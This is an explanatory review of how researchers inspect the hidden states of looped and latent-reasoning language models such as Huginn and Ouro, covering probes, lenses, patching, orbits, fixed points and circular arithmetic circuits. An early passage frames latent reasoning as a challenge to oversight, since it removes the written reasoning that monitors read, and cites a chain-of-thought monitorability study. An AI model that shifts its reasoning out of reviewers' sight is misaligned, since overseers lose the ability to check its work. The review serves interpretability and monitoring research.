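# Interpretability of latent reasoning: do recurrent language models form structured representations for arithmetic and syntax?

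## What is latent reasoning, and how do researchers look inside a recurrent language model?

In latent reasoning, a language model works toward an answer in its hidden states, the vectors of numbers it holds for each piece of text, without writing out the steps. Given 2 × 3 + 1, a model might write "2 × 3 is 6, and 6 + 1 is 7", which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. It might instead output 7 immediately, and then someone who sees only the output cannot tell whether it calculated the 6 internally.

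Some recent models run the same layers over their hidden states many times before each word, which allows more computation within those states. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) reported in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* that the hidden states of one such model, Huginn, move in circles or drift steadily on certain tokens, including numbers in arithmetic questions and words that set the structure of a response. Several different methods are needed to determine whether these patterns reflect a calculation, and whether models of this family form organised internal representations of arithmetic or sentence structure at all.

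The answer matters for oversight because developers can check a model's written reasoning by reading it, and latent reasoning removes that text. Researchers have not settled how much harder this makes oversight. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tried to detect when a hint in the question had changed a small model's answer. They found that success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words.

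### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single digits. Different models split the same text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

The model turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions but not later ones. A small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the output layer converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

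So every hidden state has an address: a token position and a layer. A model that repeats layers adds a third coordinate, the iteration.

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it spends about the same computation on an easy token as on a hard one. Writing out a chain of thought adds computation, because the model runs through its layers again for each token it writes. Recurrence adds computation with a loop, which designers have put in three different places.

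### Where the loop goes

Early recurrent networks loop over the words of a sentence. Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network reads one word at a time and updates a single hidden state by a rule of the form hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the current word and hₜ₋₁ is the previous state. Anything the network retains about earlier words must be stored in that state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory cell with learned gates that control what enters and leaves it. Long before looped transformers were trained at a large scale, researchers studied whether networks like these represent syntax and do arithmetic.

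A looped model is a transformer that recurs in depth, applying the same block of layers several times at each token. It still uses attention to look back at earlier tokens. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) traces these models from the Universal Transformer of 2018, which shared its parameters across layers and let the depth vary, through mostly theoretical and small-scale work, to the larger models Huginn and Ouro in 2025. Developers can also convert an existing model into a looped one. In *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), researchers split a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model into an input stack, a shared core and an output stack, then continued its training with the core running 4, 8 or 32 times on average.

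The remaining option is to feed a hidden state back to the model as its next input. Normally a model converts its final hidden state into a word, then converts that word into a vector for the next step. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, which skips both conversions. One marker switches the model into latent mode, where each final hidden state becomes the next input, and another switches it back to words. A hidden state that takes the place of a word is called a latent token.

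Coconut's training begins with solutions written out in full. At stage k, the developers replace the first k written steps with k × c latent tokens, where c is a number they choose, and score the model only on the remaining text. Hao and colleagues stress that this rewards whatever helps the model predict that text, and does not push a latent token to encode the step it replaced. Latent token two therefore does not necessarily contain written step two. CODI, a rival method, more strongly encourages latent tokens to encode the written steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it as training a student model to give the right answer and to match, at chosen points, the hidden states of a teacher that writes its steps out.

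### Huginn, step by step

Huginn is a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues call a proof of concept. It has only eight distinct layers: two in the prelude (P), four in the recurrent block (R) and two in the coda (C). It predicts the token after a text x as follows.

1. The prelude turns the text into vectors of 5,280 numbers, one per token: e = P(x).
2. The model draws a random starting state of the same size, s₀.
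3. The recurrent block updates the state r times: sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁). On each pass the block joins the current state and e into one double-length vector, a learned matrix squeezes that back to 5,280 numbers, and the result goes through the four layers.
4. The coda turns the last state into probabilities for the next token: p = C(sᵣ).

The state starts as random noise so that the block learns to reach the same result from any starting point. The developers took this idea from earlier work on recurrent networks that learn algorithms. They compare the loop to gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function, which can start anywhere but has to use the data at every step. The block likewise receives e on every pass, because if the input came in only at the start, the result would depend on the state's starting value.

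During training, the developers drew the number of iterations at random, with an average of 32. Most draws were below the average, and a few were far above it. At 32 iterations, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight sets of layer weights. To save memory, the developers sent the learning signal back through only the last eight iterations.

The recurrent block receives no count of which iteration it is on, so any record of how long the loop has been running must be in the hidden state, along with any information about the problem. Geiping and colleagues tried a version that received the count, but it did not work at depths beyond those in its training.

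### Ouro, and what it does differently

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, which has a simpler design. Ouro-1.4B, with 1.4 billion parameters, has 24 layers and runs the whole stack up to four times, for a maximum of 96 layer applications. It starts from the vectors for the input tokens instead of a random state, and has no prelude or coda. These vectors are supplied only once, so from the second loop on, the model gets information about the original words only from the hidden states.

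The developers first trained with eight loops, ran into sudden jumps in the training loss, and cut the number to four.

Ouro also has to make a usable prediction after every loop. At each loop, a small component called the exit gate gives the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at the first three loops, the chance of stopping is 0.1 at loop 1, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 at loop 2, and 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315 at loop 3. Loop 4 takes the remaining 0.315. Training weights the prediction error at each loop by these chances, with an extra term that keeps the gate from putting all the probability on the last loop. After training, the model stops once the running total of these chances passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would stop at loop 3, where the total reaches 0.685.

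Ouro's training pushes the state at the end of every loop into a form that the output layer can decode, which makes the states easier to read. In Huginn, states must pass through the coda before they reach the output layer.

### Fixed points

A single number is enough to show what can happen to a state that goes through the same block repeatedly. Suppose each iteration replaces the state s with 0.5s + 1. Starting from 0, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. They also approach 2 when starting from 10, running 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. At 2, the rule gives 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so 2 is a fixed point, a value that further iterations don't change.

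The "+ 1" represents the re-injected input. Replacing it with "+ 3" makes the state settle at 6. Without it, the state shrinks to 0 from any starting point, so no trace of any input remains. The state settles because of the 0.5. If the update rule is s + 1 instead, the state grows forever, and if it is 4 − s, a state that starts at 1 alternates between 3 and 1. These are one-number versions of the sliders and orbits in Huginn, states that keep drifting or keep circling.

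Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, use the version with many numbers. They write the next state as As + Be plus a nonlinear remainder, where the matrix A corresponds to the 0.5 and Be to the "+ 1". Without the remainder, the state settles if the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. They measured a spectral radius of 0.24 for Huginn and between 0.45 and 0.52 for three ordinary models that other researchers had converted into looped ones. They note that the Huginn figure deserves less weight because Huginn rescales its state inside the loop, which the linear formula ignores.

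Their direct test is more persuasive. They ran four looped models on 256 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and measured how far the state after each loop was from the state after 128 loops. The states of Huginn and two other models settled quickly, while Ouro's kept drifting. The missing re-injection is a likely cause, since removing it from small untrained networks made every variant unstable. But networks with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation, the steps that rescale the state, stayed unstable even with the input re-injected, so the missing re-injection does not fully explain the drift. The test also ran Ouro for far more loops than it was trained with.

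After the loop in Huginn has settled, the state still changes as it goes through the four layers of the block, but each layer produces the same vector on every pass. When researchers say that a state has reached a fixed point, they are comparing states at the same place in the block.

### The instruments

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a collection of hidden states varies most, and each state's position along them. Geiping and colleagues pooled the states of all tokens in a text over all iterations, kept the first six directions and showed them in three two-dimensional plots. Because PCA uses no information about the task, it can show that states move in a circle, but working out what the circle means takes other evidence.

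A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a label from a language model's hidden states, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. It is scored by its accuracy on hidden states that were not in its training data. The language model stays fixed throughout, which is the method's weak point. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe and the model are separate systems, so the probe's success does not show whether the model uses the information.

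The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one. It normalises the state, multiplies it by the output layer's matrix, and ranks the model's vocabulary by the resulting scores. It needs no training. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. They warn against taking the list too literally, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model depends on may never show up as a top-ranked token.

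The coda lens adapts this method to Huginn. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) pass the intermediate state through the two coda layers before applying the output layer. The result is still a ranking of the vocabulary, but the decoder is much stronger. However, the developers trained this decoder only on outputs of the recurrent block's fourth layer. With 16 iterations, a token passes through 68 layers, and either lens can be applied to the state after any of them. Lu and colleagues found that the two lenses can give very different rankings for the same state.

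Activation patching changes a model's computation rather than only observing it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method that starts with two similar prompts, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the second, replaces one hidden state with the corresponding saved one, and checks how the prediction changes. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the patched state carries information about the landmark that the model later uses.

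The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying a state from a correct run into an incorrect one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If the answer needs two components, A and B, repairing only A in an incorrect run does nothing when B is still broken, but damaging only A in a correct run ruins the answer. A patch with no effect is therefore weaker evidence of irrelevance than it seems, unless the experimenter chose the direction carefully.

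### Present, readable, used

These methods support claims of different strength, and much of the disagreement about latent reasoning comes from confusing those claims. A circle in a PCA plot is evidence that a pattern is present. A probe or lens that recovers a 6 from the state is evidence that the value is readable by that method and at that point. Neither shows that the model uses the value to produce its output. To show that, researchers have to change the value and see the answer change to match. Philosophers have made a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system represents something only if, among other conditions, it uses that information to perform the task.

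The three do differ in practice. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made ten copies of each maths word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their hidden states at the end of the prompt had to come from that digit. In Ouro-1.4B, a probe that worked on the differences within each set of ten identified the digit 92 to 97 percent of the time, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right 15 to 23 percent of the time. The digit was present but barely readable with the ordinary probe, so a researcher using only that probe might well have concluded that it was absent.

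Merin found the opposite mismatch in Qwen2.5-7B, a standard transformer without loops. The model was asked for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, which requires identifying the country without writing it. At one token late in the prompt, a probe read the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy from layer 12 onward. But replacing the entire hidden state at that token with one from a prompt about a different country did not change the answer, so the probe's high accuracy did not mean that the answer depended on the information there. The model did depend on the country at an earlier token, where replacing only the part of the state that encoded it redirected the answer in most cases.

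## What shapes do the hidden states trace, and how common are they?

The reports of circles and drifts in Huginn come from three conversations: a maths question, a trivia question about Goethe's *Faust*, and a request for help making a bomb. Geiping and colleagues followed the model's hidden states through the loop in each and picked a few tokens to display. They call the examples qualitative and did not count how often each shape occurs.

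They looked at the states in two ways. First, they ran the loop 128 times, took the last state as an estimate of where the token was heading, and measured each earlier state's distance from it, using all 5,280 numbers in the state. The distance shrank at very different speeds for different tokens. The bomb request includes the sentence "Someone at school really wronged me", and the states settled slowly on "really wronged" and at the start of the model's reply. Even the three identical dots of an ellipsis settled at different speeds, so the speed depends on the preceding text as well as on the token itself. On "school", the distance rose and fell instead of shrinking steadily.

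The other method was PCA. In the plots of the first six directions, the states of many tokens move to a point and stay there, as they do for the middle tokens of the name "Goethe". The main example of an orbit comes from the maths question that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelet every morning". The state at "3" quickly falls into a loop, visible in all three pairs of directions. Geiping and colleagues also saw orbits at "makes", in the same question, and at "thinks". In the bomb request, the state at "wrong" (the first part of "wronged") drifts in one direction, which makes it a slider.

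Huginn's developers trained it only to predict the next token, so its training objective didn't specify these shapes. Developers of some earlier models used an objective that pushes states toward a fixed point.

### Observation and suggestion

Geiping and colleagues offer their explanations as possibilities and ran no experiments to test them. They suggest that orbits could serve a similar purpose to the periodic patterns that place numbers around circles in some ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic. They describe "makes" and "thinks" as tokens that determine the structure of the response. They also suggest that a slider could let the model count its iterations. In a caption, they restrict the rotation to mathematical reasoning and "thinking tokens", but in the main text they describe it as extending far beyond arithmetic.

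Attention in Huginn reaches only backward, so the state at "3" can draw only on that token, the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message) and the words "Claire makes a". It has no information about weeks or dozens, so the orbit there cannot be the calculation 3 × 28 ÷ 12 = 7. The state could still hold the number in some form that later tokens use by attending back to it. The orbit on "makes" is harder to connect with arithmetic, because that word comes before the 3 and its state cannot contain the number.

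### The same shape from different starting points

Huginn's loop starts from random noise, so Geiping and colleagues tested whether the circles depended on the starting state by restarting the loop from up to five different noise vectors. Each time, a given token reached the same fixed point or followed the same orbit or drift. For some single tokens, they also plotted the first 40 PCA directions instead of six, with the same result. The loop's long-run behaviour therefore depends on the input and not on the starting state, which they call path independence, a term from a 2022 paper by Cem Anil and others.

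The one-number rules from earlier show why this is informative. The rule 0.5s + 1 is path independent because every start leads to 2. The rule 4 − s alternates between 3 and 1 from a start of 1, and between 4 and 0 from a start of 0, so it is not path independent, because the size of the swing depends on where the state began. For an orbit to look the same from every start, the loop has to pull in states that begin too far out and push out states that begin too far in, and a linear rule cannot do both.

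So the orbits depend on the text rather than the noise. That makes them worth explaining, but it is not evidence that they contribute to the model's computation, since a pendulum also comes to rest in the same place however it starts, without computing anything.

### Counting orbits and sliders

Blayney and colleagues wrote an algorithm that uses cosine similarity to sort each token by its long-run behaviour. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

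1. Run the loop 128 times and record how similar the state after each iteration is to the final state.
2. If at least 90 percent of these similarities are 0.95 or higher, label the token a fixed point and stop.
3. Otherwise, subtract the straight line that best fits the series and split the remainder into waves of different frequencies. If the strongest wave swings by at least 0.05 from trough to peak and completes at least two cycles, label the token an orbit.
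4. Otherwise, if the fitted line rises by more than 0.05 over the whole run, label it a slider.
5. Label anything left over "unknown".

They applied this to every token in the test set of GSM8K, the source of the omelette question, under four set-ups. The first had no system prompt. The second used the long prompt from Geiping and colleagues' orbit plots, which describes the model as Huginn, a careful and curious assistant. The third was a control that replaced every token of that prompt with a meaningless padding token, to check whether length alone made the difference. The fourth used the one-sentence maths prompt from Huginn's benchmark tests. The rates for Huginn were as follows.

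| System prompt | Tokens that orbit | Tokens that slide | Questions with at least one orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | 0.13% | 0.00% | 2.50% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.23% |
| None | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.53% |
| Short maths prompt | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.38% |

Even with the long prompt, only about one token in 770 orbits. In a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one, every token rate rounds to zero. The algorithm found an orbit in one of that model's 1,319 questions (0.08 percent), and only without a system prompt.

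The long prompt raised the rate of orbits roughly tenfold, so Geiping and colleagues made their plots under conditions that favour orbits. The prompt's length does not seem to be the reason, since fewer questions contained an orbit with padding than with no prompt, although more contained a slider. But padding is a rough control, because a long run of it is strange as well as meaningless. An unrelated passage of ordinary prose would have been a better comparison.

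These figures count against the idea that Huginn generally handles numbers by rotating them. GSM8K questions are full of numbers, yet 97.5 percent of them contain no detected orbit on any token, even with the prompt that produces the most orbits. With the short maths prompt, Huginn answers about 38 percent of the test questions correctly under lenient scoring (around 500 questions), but the algorithm found orbits in only five questions. A detectable orbit on a number in the question is therefore clearly not necessary for a correct answer. The per-question rates cover only the tokens of the question, so orbits might still occur while the model writes its answer.

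The rarity of drifting states is also evidence against the idea that the model uses them to count iterations. A drifting state could track the iteration number, which the block isn't given, but if the model relied on this, drift would probably appear on far more than one token in ten thousand.

### How much the count depends on the thresholds

Blayney and colleagues advise caution about the exact rates. They had no external standard for what counts as an orbit, so they set the thresholds by looking at the trajectories and checking that the labels agreed with intuition. Other settings gave quite different rates, but across the settings they tried, behaviour other than a fixed point was rare and the long prompt made it more common.

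The algorithm tests for fixed points first, and its threshold is loose. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Suppose a state circles forever around a centre, in a plane at right angles to the line from the origin to that centre. If the circle's radius is under 16 percent of the centre's distance from the origin, every similarity stays above 0.95, and the algorithm classifies the token as a fixed point. Small, permanent orbits could therefore be more common than the table indicates. Some of the published orbits may well be small, because differences between tokens dominate the PCA plots of whole conversations, and Geiping and colleagues zoom in to show the swirls on the maths question.

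*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses a different standard for Huginn, counting a token as converged once the change in its state falls below 2 percent per iteration and stays there. A circle with a radius of 10 percent and a period of ten iterations would move the state by about 6 percent each time, so it would fail this test but pass the other one. By the 2 percent standard, tokens in the same text converge at different depths, and a later token can settle before an earlier one. Position predicts depth only weakly (rank correlation 0.14). This fits the earlier observation about the three dots and suggests that settling does not simply spread from left to right.

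Blayney and colleagues also reproduced the plot for the omelette question and traced the states between the four layers of the recurrent block, where the orbits appeared too. A token like "3" moves in two cycles at once, a short one through the four layers and a slower one over many iterations. In the question with the largest orbit, the general pattern of attention still hardly changed from one iteration to the next, apart from some variation in how much attention went to the first token. The team leaves explaining the orbits to future work.

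### Which looped models settle

The hidden states show a simpler pattern when averaged over tokens. In the 128-loop test by Blayney and colleagues, Huginn, the converted Llama and a model called Parcae all settled, and only Ouro drifted. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) found similar behavior inside Huginn's attention, where each token has a key, which determines how strongly other tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. Over 32 iterations, both moved toward a fixed point, the values more slowly than the keys.

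Small steps between loops do not prove that a state has settled. In Ouro too, the difference between one loop's state and the next kept falling to a low level, yet the state continued to move away from where it had been. Similarly, the terms of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, but the total grows without limit. Distance does not indicate direction, so this measurement cannot show whether Ouro's drift is a slider, meaning a steady movement one way. Ouro also normally runs only four loops, too few for an orbit with a period of ten to complete half a turn.

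The linear approximation As + Be shows how input injection, which supplies the text again on every pass, helps a state settle. Without injection, a model carries its old state forward, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1, on the border between settling and growing. With injection, a learned matrix mixes the old state with the input. Blayney and colleagues prove that this mixing brings the spectral radius below 1 in very wide models with the usual random initial weights and no normalisation in the loop.

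They then tested the spectral radius alone by training several versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model, with A replaced by a single number set between 0.25 and 1. Training used up to 16 iterations. Beyond that, the hidden states of the version set to 1 kept growing and its predictions got worse, while the version set to 0.25 remained stable. Since little else differed between the versions, this is better evidence for the role of stability than a comparison of Huginn with Ouro, which differ in almost everything.

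Their experiments with untrained networks also showed that cosine similarity can make states appear to converge when they don't. In one design without injection, the states grew in length without limit, so each new update was too small by comparison to change their direction much. Huginn rescales its state at the end of every pass, so this problem does not affect the count of its orbits.

### How an orbit can arise without a purpose

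A state that is slow to settle can look like one that orbits. Near a fixed point, if δ is the difference between the state and the fixed point, the difference after one more iteration is approximately Jδ, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) describes how a small change in the state affects the next state. The eigenvalues of J determine how δ changes. A real eigenvalue of 0.5 halves δ along one direction at each iteration. A complex pair of eigenvalues with size r and angle θ multiplies δ by r and rotates it by θ at each iteration, within the pair's plane and in suitable coordinates. If r is below 1, the state spirals inward.

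For example, if r = 0.98 and θ = 36° (illustrative values, not measurements of Huginn), the state completes a turn every ten iterations. After 32 iterations, the average in Huginn's training, it has gone round 3.2 times and is still at 52 percent of its original distance from the fixed point. A plot of those 32 iterations would look much like an orbit, although the state is converging to the fixed point. By iteration 128, the distance would be down to 8 percent.

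A slider can arise in the same way. If θ is zero and r is still 0.98, the state moves toward its fixed point in a straight line, covering 2 percent of the remaining distance at each iteration. Over a short run, this is hard to distinguish from a drift that never ends.

Large matrices with no particular structure mostly have complex eigenvalues, so rotation needs no special explanation, but an eigenvalue magnitude as close to 1 as 0.98 would. Huginn's low spectral radius does not rule out such a magnitude, because it describes only A and not what the block's four layers do to the state. Path independence is some evidence against slow spiralling, since spirals from different starting states should differ in size. But the first few iterations might bring all the runs onto nearly the same path, and then the spirals would coincide.

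In untrained networks with 16 layers, input injection and one common arrangement of normalisation, some of the random initialisations that Blayney and colleagues tried produced oscillation instead of a fixed point. These networks had learned nothing, so their oscillations cannot have been a method for solving anything.

Among trained models, the most direct evidence comes from small ones that solve puzzles. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied one model whose state flips back and forth near the solution of a Sudoku and another whose state spirals. They took a state that was already close to its final value, halved or removed only the oscillating part, and let the model continue as normal. The rest of the state then settled sooner, by about as much as the eigenvalues predicted, and the model that flips still gave the same answer, so the oscillation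 was only causing delay at that stage. But when they suppressed the flipping throughout, starting before the answer had stabilised, the model solved fewer puzzles, which suggests that the flipping is useful early on.

Park and Rusch also built a model in which rotating a token's state provably cannot affect the output. The model solves 97.9 percent of a hard set of Sudokus, and its states can keep rotating after the answer has settled. Permanent rotation in a capable model can therefore have no effect on its output. Park and Rusch also cite 2026 work by Gunn Kim, who found that among looped transformers with the same design, training objective and performance, some can settle while others keep moving indefinitely. If equally good models differ in this way, the task does not require the motion.

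Orbits can also make a model's answer unreliable. Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, show a maze-solving model whose state goes round a loop without settling. Its prediction alternates between correct and incorrect, so the answer depends on when the model stops iterating. To remedy this, they average the predictions over many iterations. In some settings, models trained this way settle less often than before but are still highly accurate.

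All these models are far smaller than Huginn and work on grids instead of text, so none of the results applies to it directly. But they show that the shape of a trajectory is a poor guide to its role. Removing the circling part of a state and checking the output, as Park and Rusch did, could show whether the circling at the "3" in the omelette question affects Huginn's output.

### Could PCA have drawn the circles?

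PCA can produce smooth curves from data that contain no cycles. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analysed a random walk, in which a point takes each step in a fresh random direction. They proved that if the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the position along the k-th PCA direction follows a cosine, cos(πkt/n), where t is the current step and n is the total number of steps. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. Huginn's states have 5,280 dimensions and the longest runs have 128 iterations, so there are also many more dimensions than steps.

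The formula gives the first direction half a cosine cycle over the whole walk, the second a full cycle, the third one and a half, and so on. Half a cycle moves steadily from one end to the other, which looks like a slider on a plot. Plotting the first two directions together gives a single U-shaped arc. Later pairs give curves that loop and cross themselves, known as Lissajous curves. The first few directions capture most of the variance, with 61 percent in the first and 15 percent in the second, so the plots seem to show nearly everything. The cosines persist even when something pulls the walk back toward a centre, as a loop pulls a state toward its fixed point.

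Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of brain activity. In 2023, Max Shinn called it "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA produces from data that contain none. Commenting on his paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) stress that methods like PCA optimise for particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the explanation that seems most intuitive.

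This could explain why the Huginn plots show smooth paths, gentle arcs, drifts along one direction, and loops only in the later pairs. A PCA plot is therefore weaker evidence for a slider than for the other unusual shape.

However, the proof does not exactly fit the Huginn plots, because it concerns PCA on a single random walk, whereas Geiping and colleagues pooled all the tokens in a conversation. Much of the variance in pooled data comes from differences between tokens. In their plots, for example, the first two directions clearly separate the system prompt from everything else. A single random walk would look jagged if plotted along directions determined by other tokens. Smooth curves could still appear if many tokens moved in similarly gradual ways, so pooling weakens the objection but does not remove it.

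Other observations do not depend on PCA. The distance at "school" rose and fell in the full space. The algorithm of Blayney and colleagues also works on full-length states, and it requires at least two cycles, so a single bend in the curve does not count as an orbit. The artefact also does not easily explain why, in the same six directions, most tokens of a conversation converge to a point while a few orbit. Independent random walks from five different starts would not end up on the same path either. So at least some orbits in Huginn are real movements of the state, although they are rare.

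For any particular token, changing the number of iterations can help distinguish a real orbit from a random walk. Under the formula, doubling the number of iterations doubles the period of each cosine in a random walk, but a real orbit with a period of ten iterations keeps that period however long the run lasts. A round path on a PCA plot also requires both directions to oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, whereas the formula gives each direction a different frequency.

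### Small steps inside a loop, larger ones between loops

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, measured how hidden states move as well as plotting them. They trained a 12-layer model, about the size of the original small GPT-2, in which layer 4 repeats by itself, layers 5 and 6 repeat as a pair, and layer 7 repeats by itself. For each iteration, they recorded the length of the state's step and the cosine of the angle between that step and the previous one.

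Within each loop, the steps shrank quickly, usually within five to ten iterations. The cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65 in the later stages of training, so each step turned about 50 to 60 degrees from the last. The state moved much further when it passed from one loop to the next than in an average step inside a loop. The two scales in the paper's title are these small refinements within a loop and the larger changes between loops. Huginn has only one recurrent block, so it has no direct counterpart to the second scale.

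Pappone and colleagues describe the motion inside a loop as a spiral, and their PCA plots show tight arcs. The cosines are consistent with a spiral but do not establish one, because they do not show whether successive turns stay in one plane. A state heading straight for its fixed point would give values near 1, and a plain random walk in many dimensions would give values near 0. If the state turned in a single plane, 50 to 60 degrees per step would complete a circle in six or seven iterations. But a random walk with momentum, in which each step keeps 50 to 65 percent of the previous one, would produce the same cosines, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that PCA also turns such walks into smooth curves. The model's shrinking steps distinguish it from such a walk.

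The team also used the geometry to decide when to stop the loop. A rule that stops when steps become short can fail in a spiral, where steps may keep a constant length while changing direction. Their rule instead stops when the difference between consecutive steps becomes small. Loosening its threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality, so the last part of the motion contributes little to the next word in this model. A loose threshold on step length did damage the predictions, so the loop can also stop too early.

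Pappone and colleagues note that their evidence is observational and comes from a single small model with one pattern of loops. They also averaged their measurements over tokens, and an average would hardly change if one token in 770 behaved like the "3" in the omelette question.

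## Would a circular pattern show that a model is doing arithmetic?

A transformer can add numbers by arranging them around a circle. Geiping and colleagues had this in mind when they compared Huginn's orbits with the periodic patterns in a small transformer that Neel Nanda and others had trained on addition. Researchers know in detail what the circles in that transformer do. But each point on those circles represents a different number, while an orbit is the path of a single token's state. Nobody appears to have shown that the two are connected in Huginn.

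### Adding by rotation

The last digit of a sum behaves like a position on a clock with ten marks, spaced 36° apart. The digit 7 sits at 252° and 5 at 180°. Their angles add up to 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. This is addition modulo 10, which keeps only the remainder after division by 10.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) traced this method in a one-layer transformer they trained on addition modulo 113. The model receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

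1. The vectors for the input tokens place a on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b. The angle for each unit is w = 2πk/113, where k, the frequency, is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle.
2. Attention and the feed-forward network combine these into the point for a + b, using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
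3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)) and adds up the scores from several frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct c gets the top score. For 7 + 5 on the ten-mark clock, the correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.81, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

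With 113 numbers on a single circle, the second-best answer would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1. The model therefore uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the numbers 8 away from the correct one, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is almost a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, those same numbers are nearly opposite the correct answer and score −0.99. Only the correct answer scores well at every frequency, so it has the highest total.

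### How Nanda and colleagues tested the mechanism

The model trained on 30 percent of the possible pairs. It first memorised them and much later began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, so it must have learned a general method. The circles in its input vectors were a clue to that method but did not prove it. Those vectors contain six strong frequencies, but only five seem to matter later in the model, so one of the circles appears to play little part in the calculation.

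The stronger evidence comes from ablation, which means removing part of a computation to see what fails. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores increased the model's error considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the error by 70 percent.

They ran a similar test on the feed-forward network, using ten directions in its activity, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the error, and removing them made the model worse than random guessing. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with sine and cosine formulas, which increased the error by only 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged. The circles are therefore necessary for the answers and close to sufficient.

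Models that represent numbers on circles can still add them in different ways. In 2023, Zhong and others found that some small transformers place numbers on circles but combine them by a method they named "Pizza", which differs from the "Clock" method described above.

Researchers can also miss a circle by putting the numbers in the wrong order. Small transformers that learn multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the pattern becomes simple if the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give them. The model multiplies numbers by adding their positions on this reordered circle. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 2 is two steps from the start and 4 is four steps from it. Adding these gives six steps, a full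 turn back to 1, which is the remainder when 2 × 4 = 8 is divided by 7.

Models that don't predict tokens can also use this method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same kind of trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned modular addition from pictures.

### Circles in pretrained language models

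Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so it is less obvious why a language model would use circles for it. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model then answered 99.7 percent of unseen sums correctly. Each part of the model contributes scores to the possible answers, and the researchers used Fourier analysis to split these scores into waves of different lengths.

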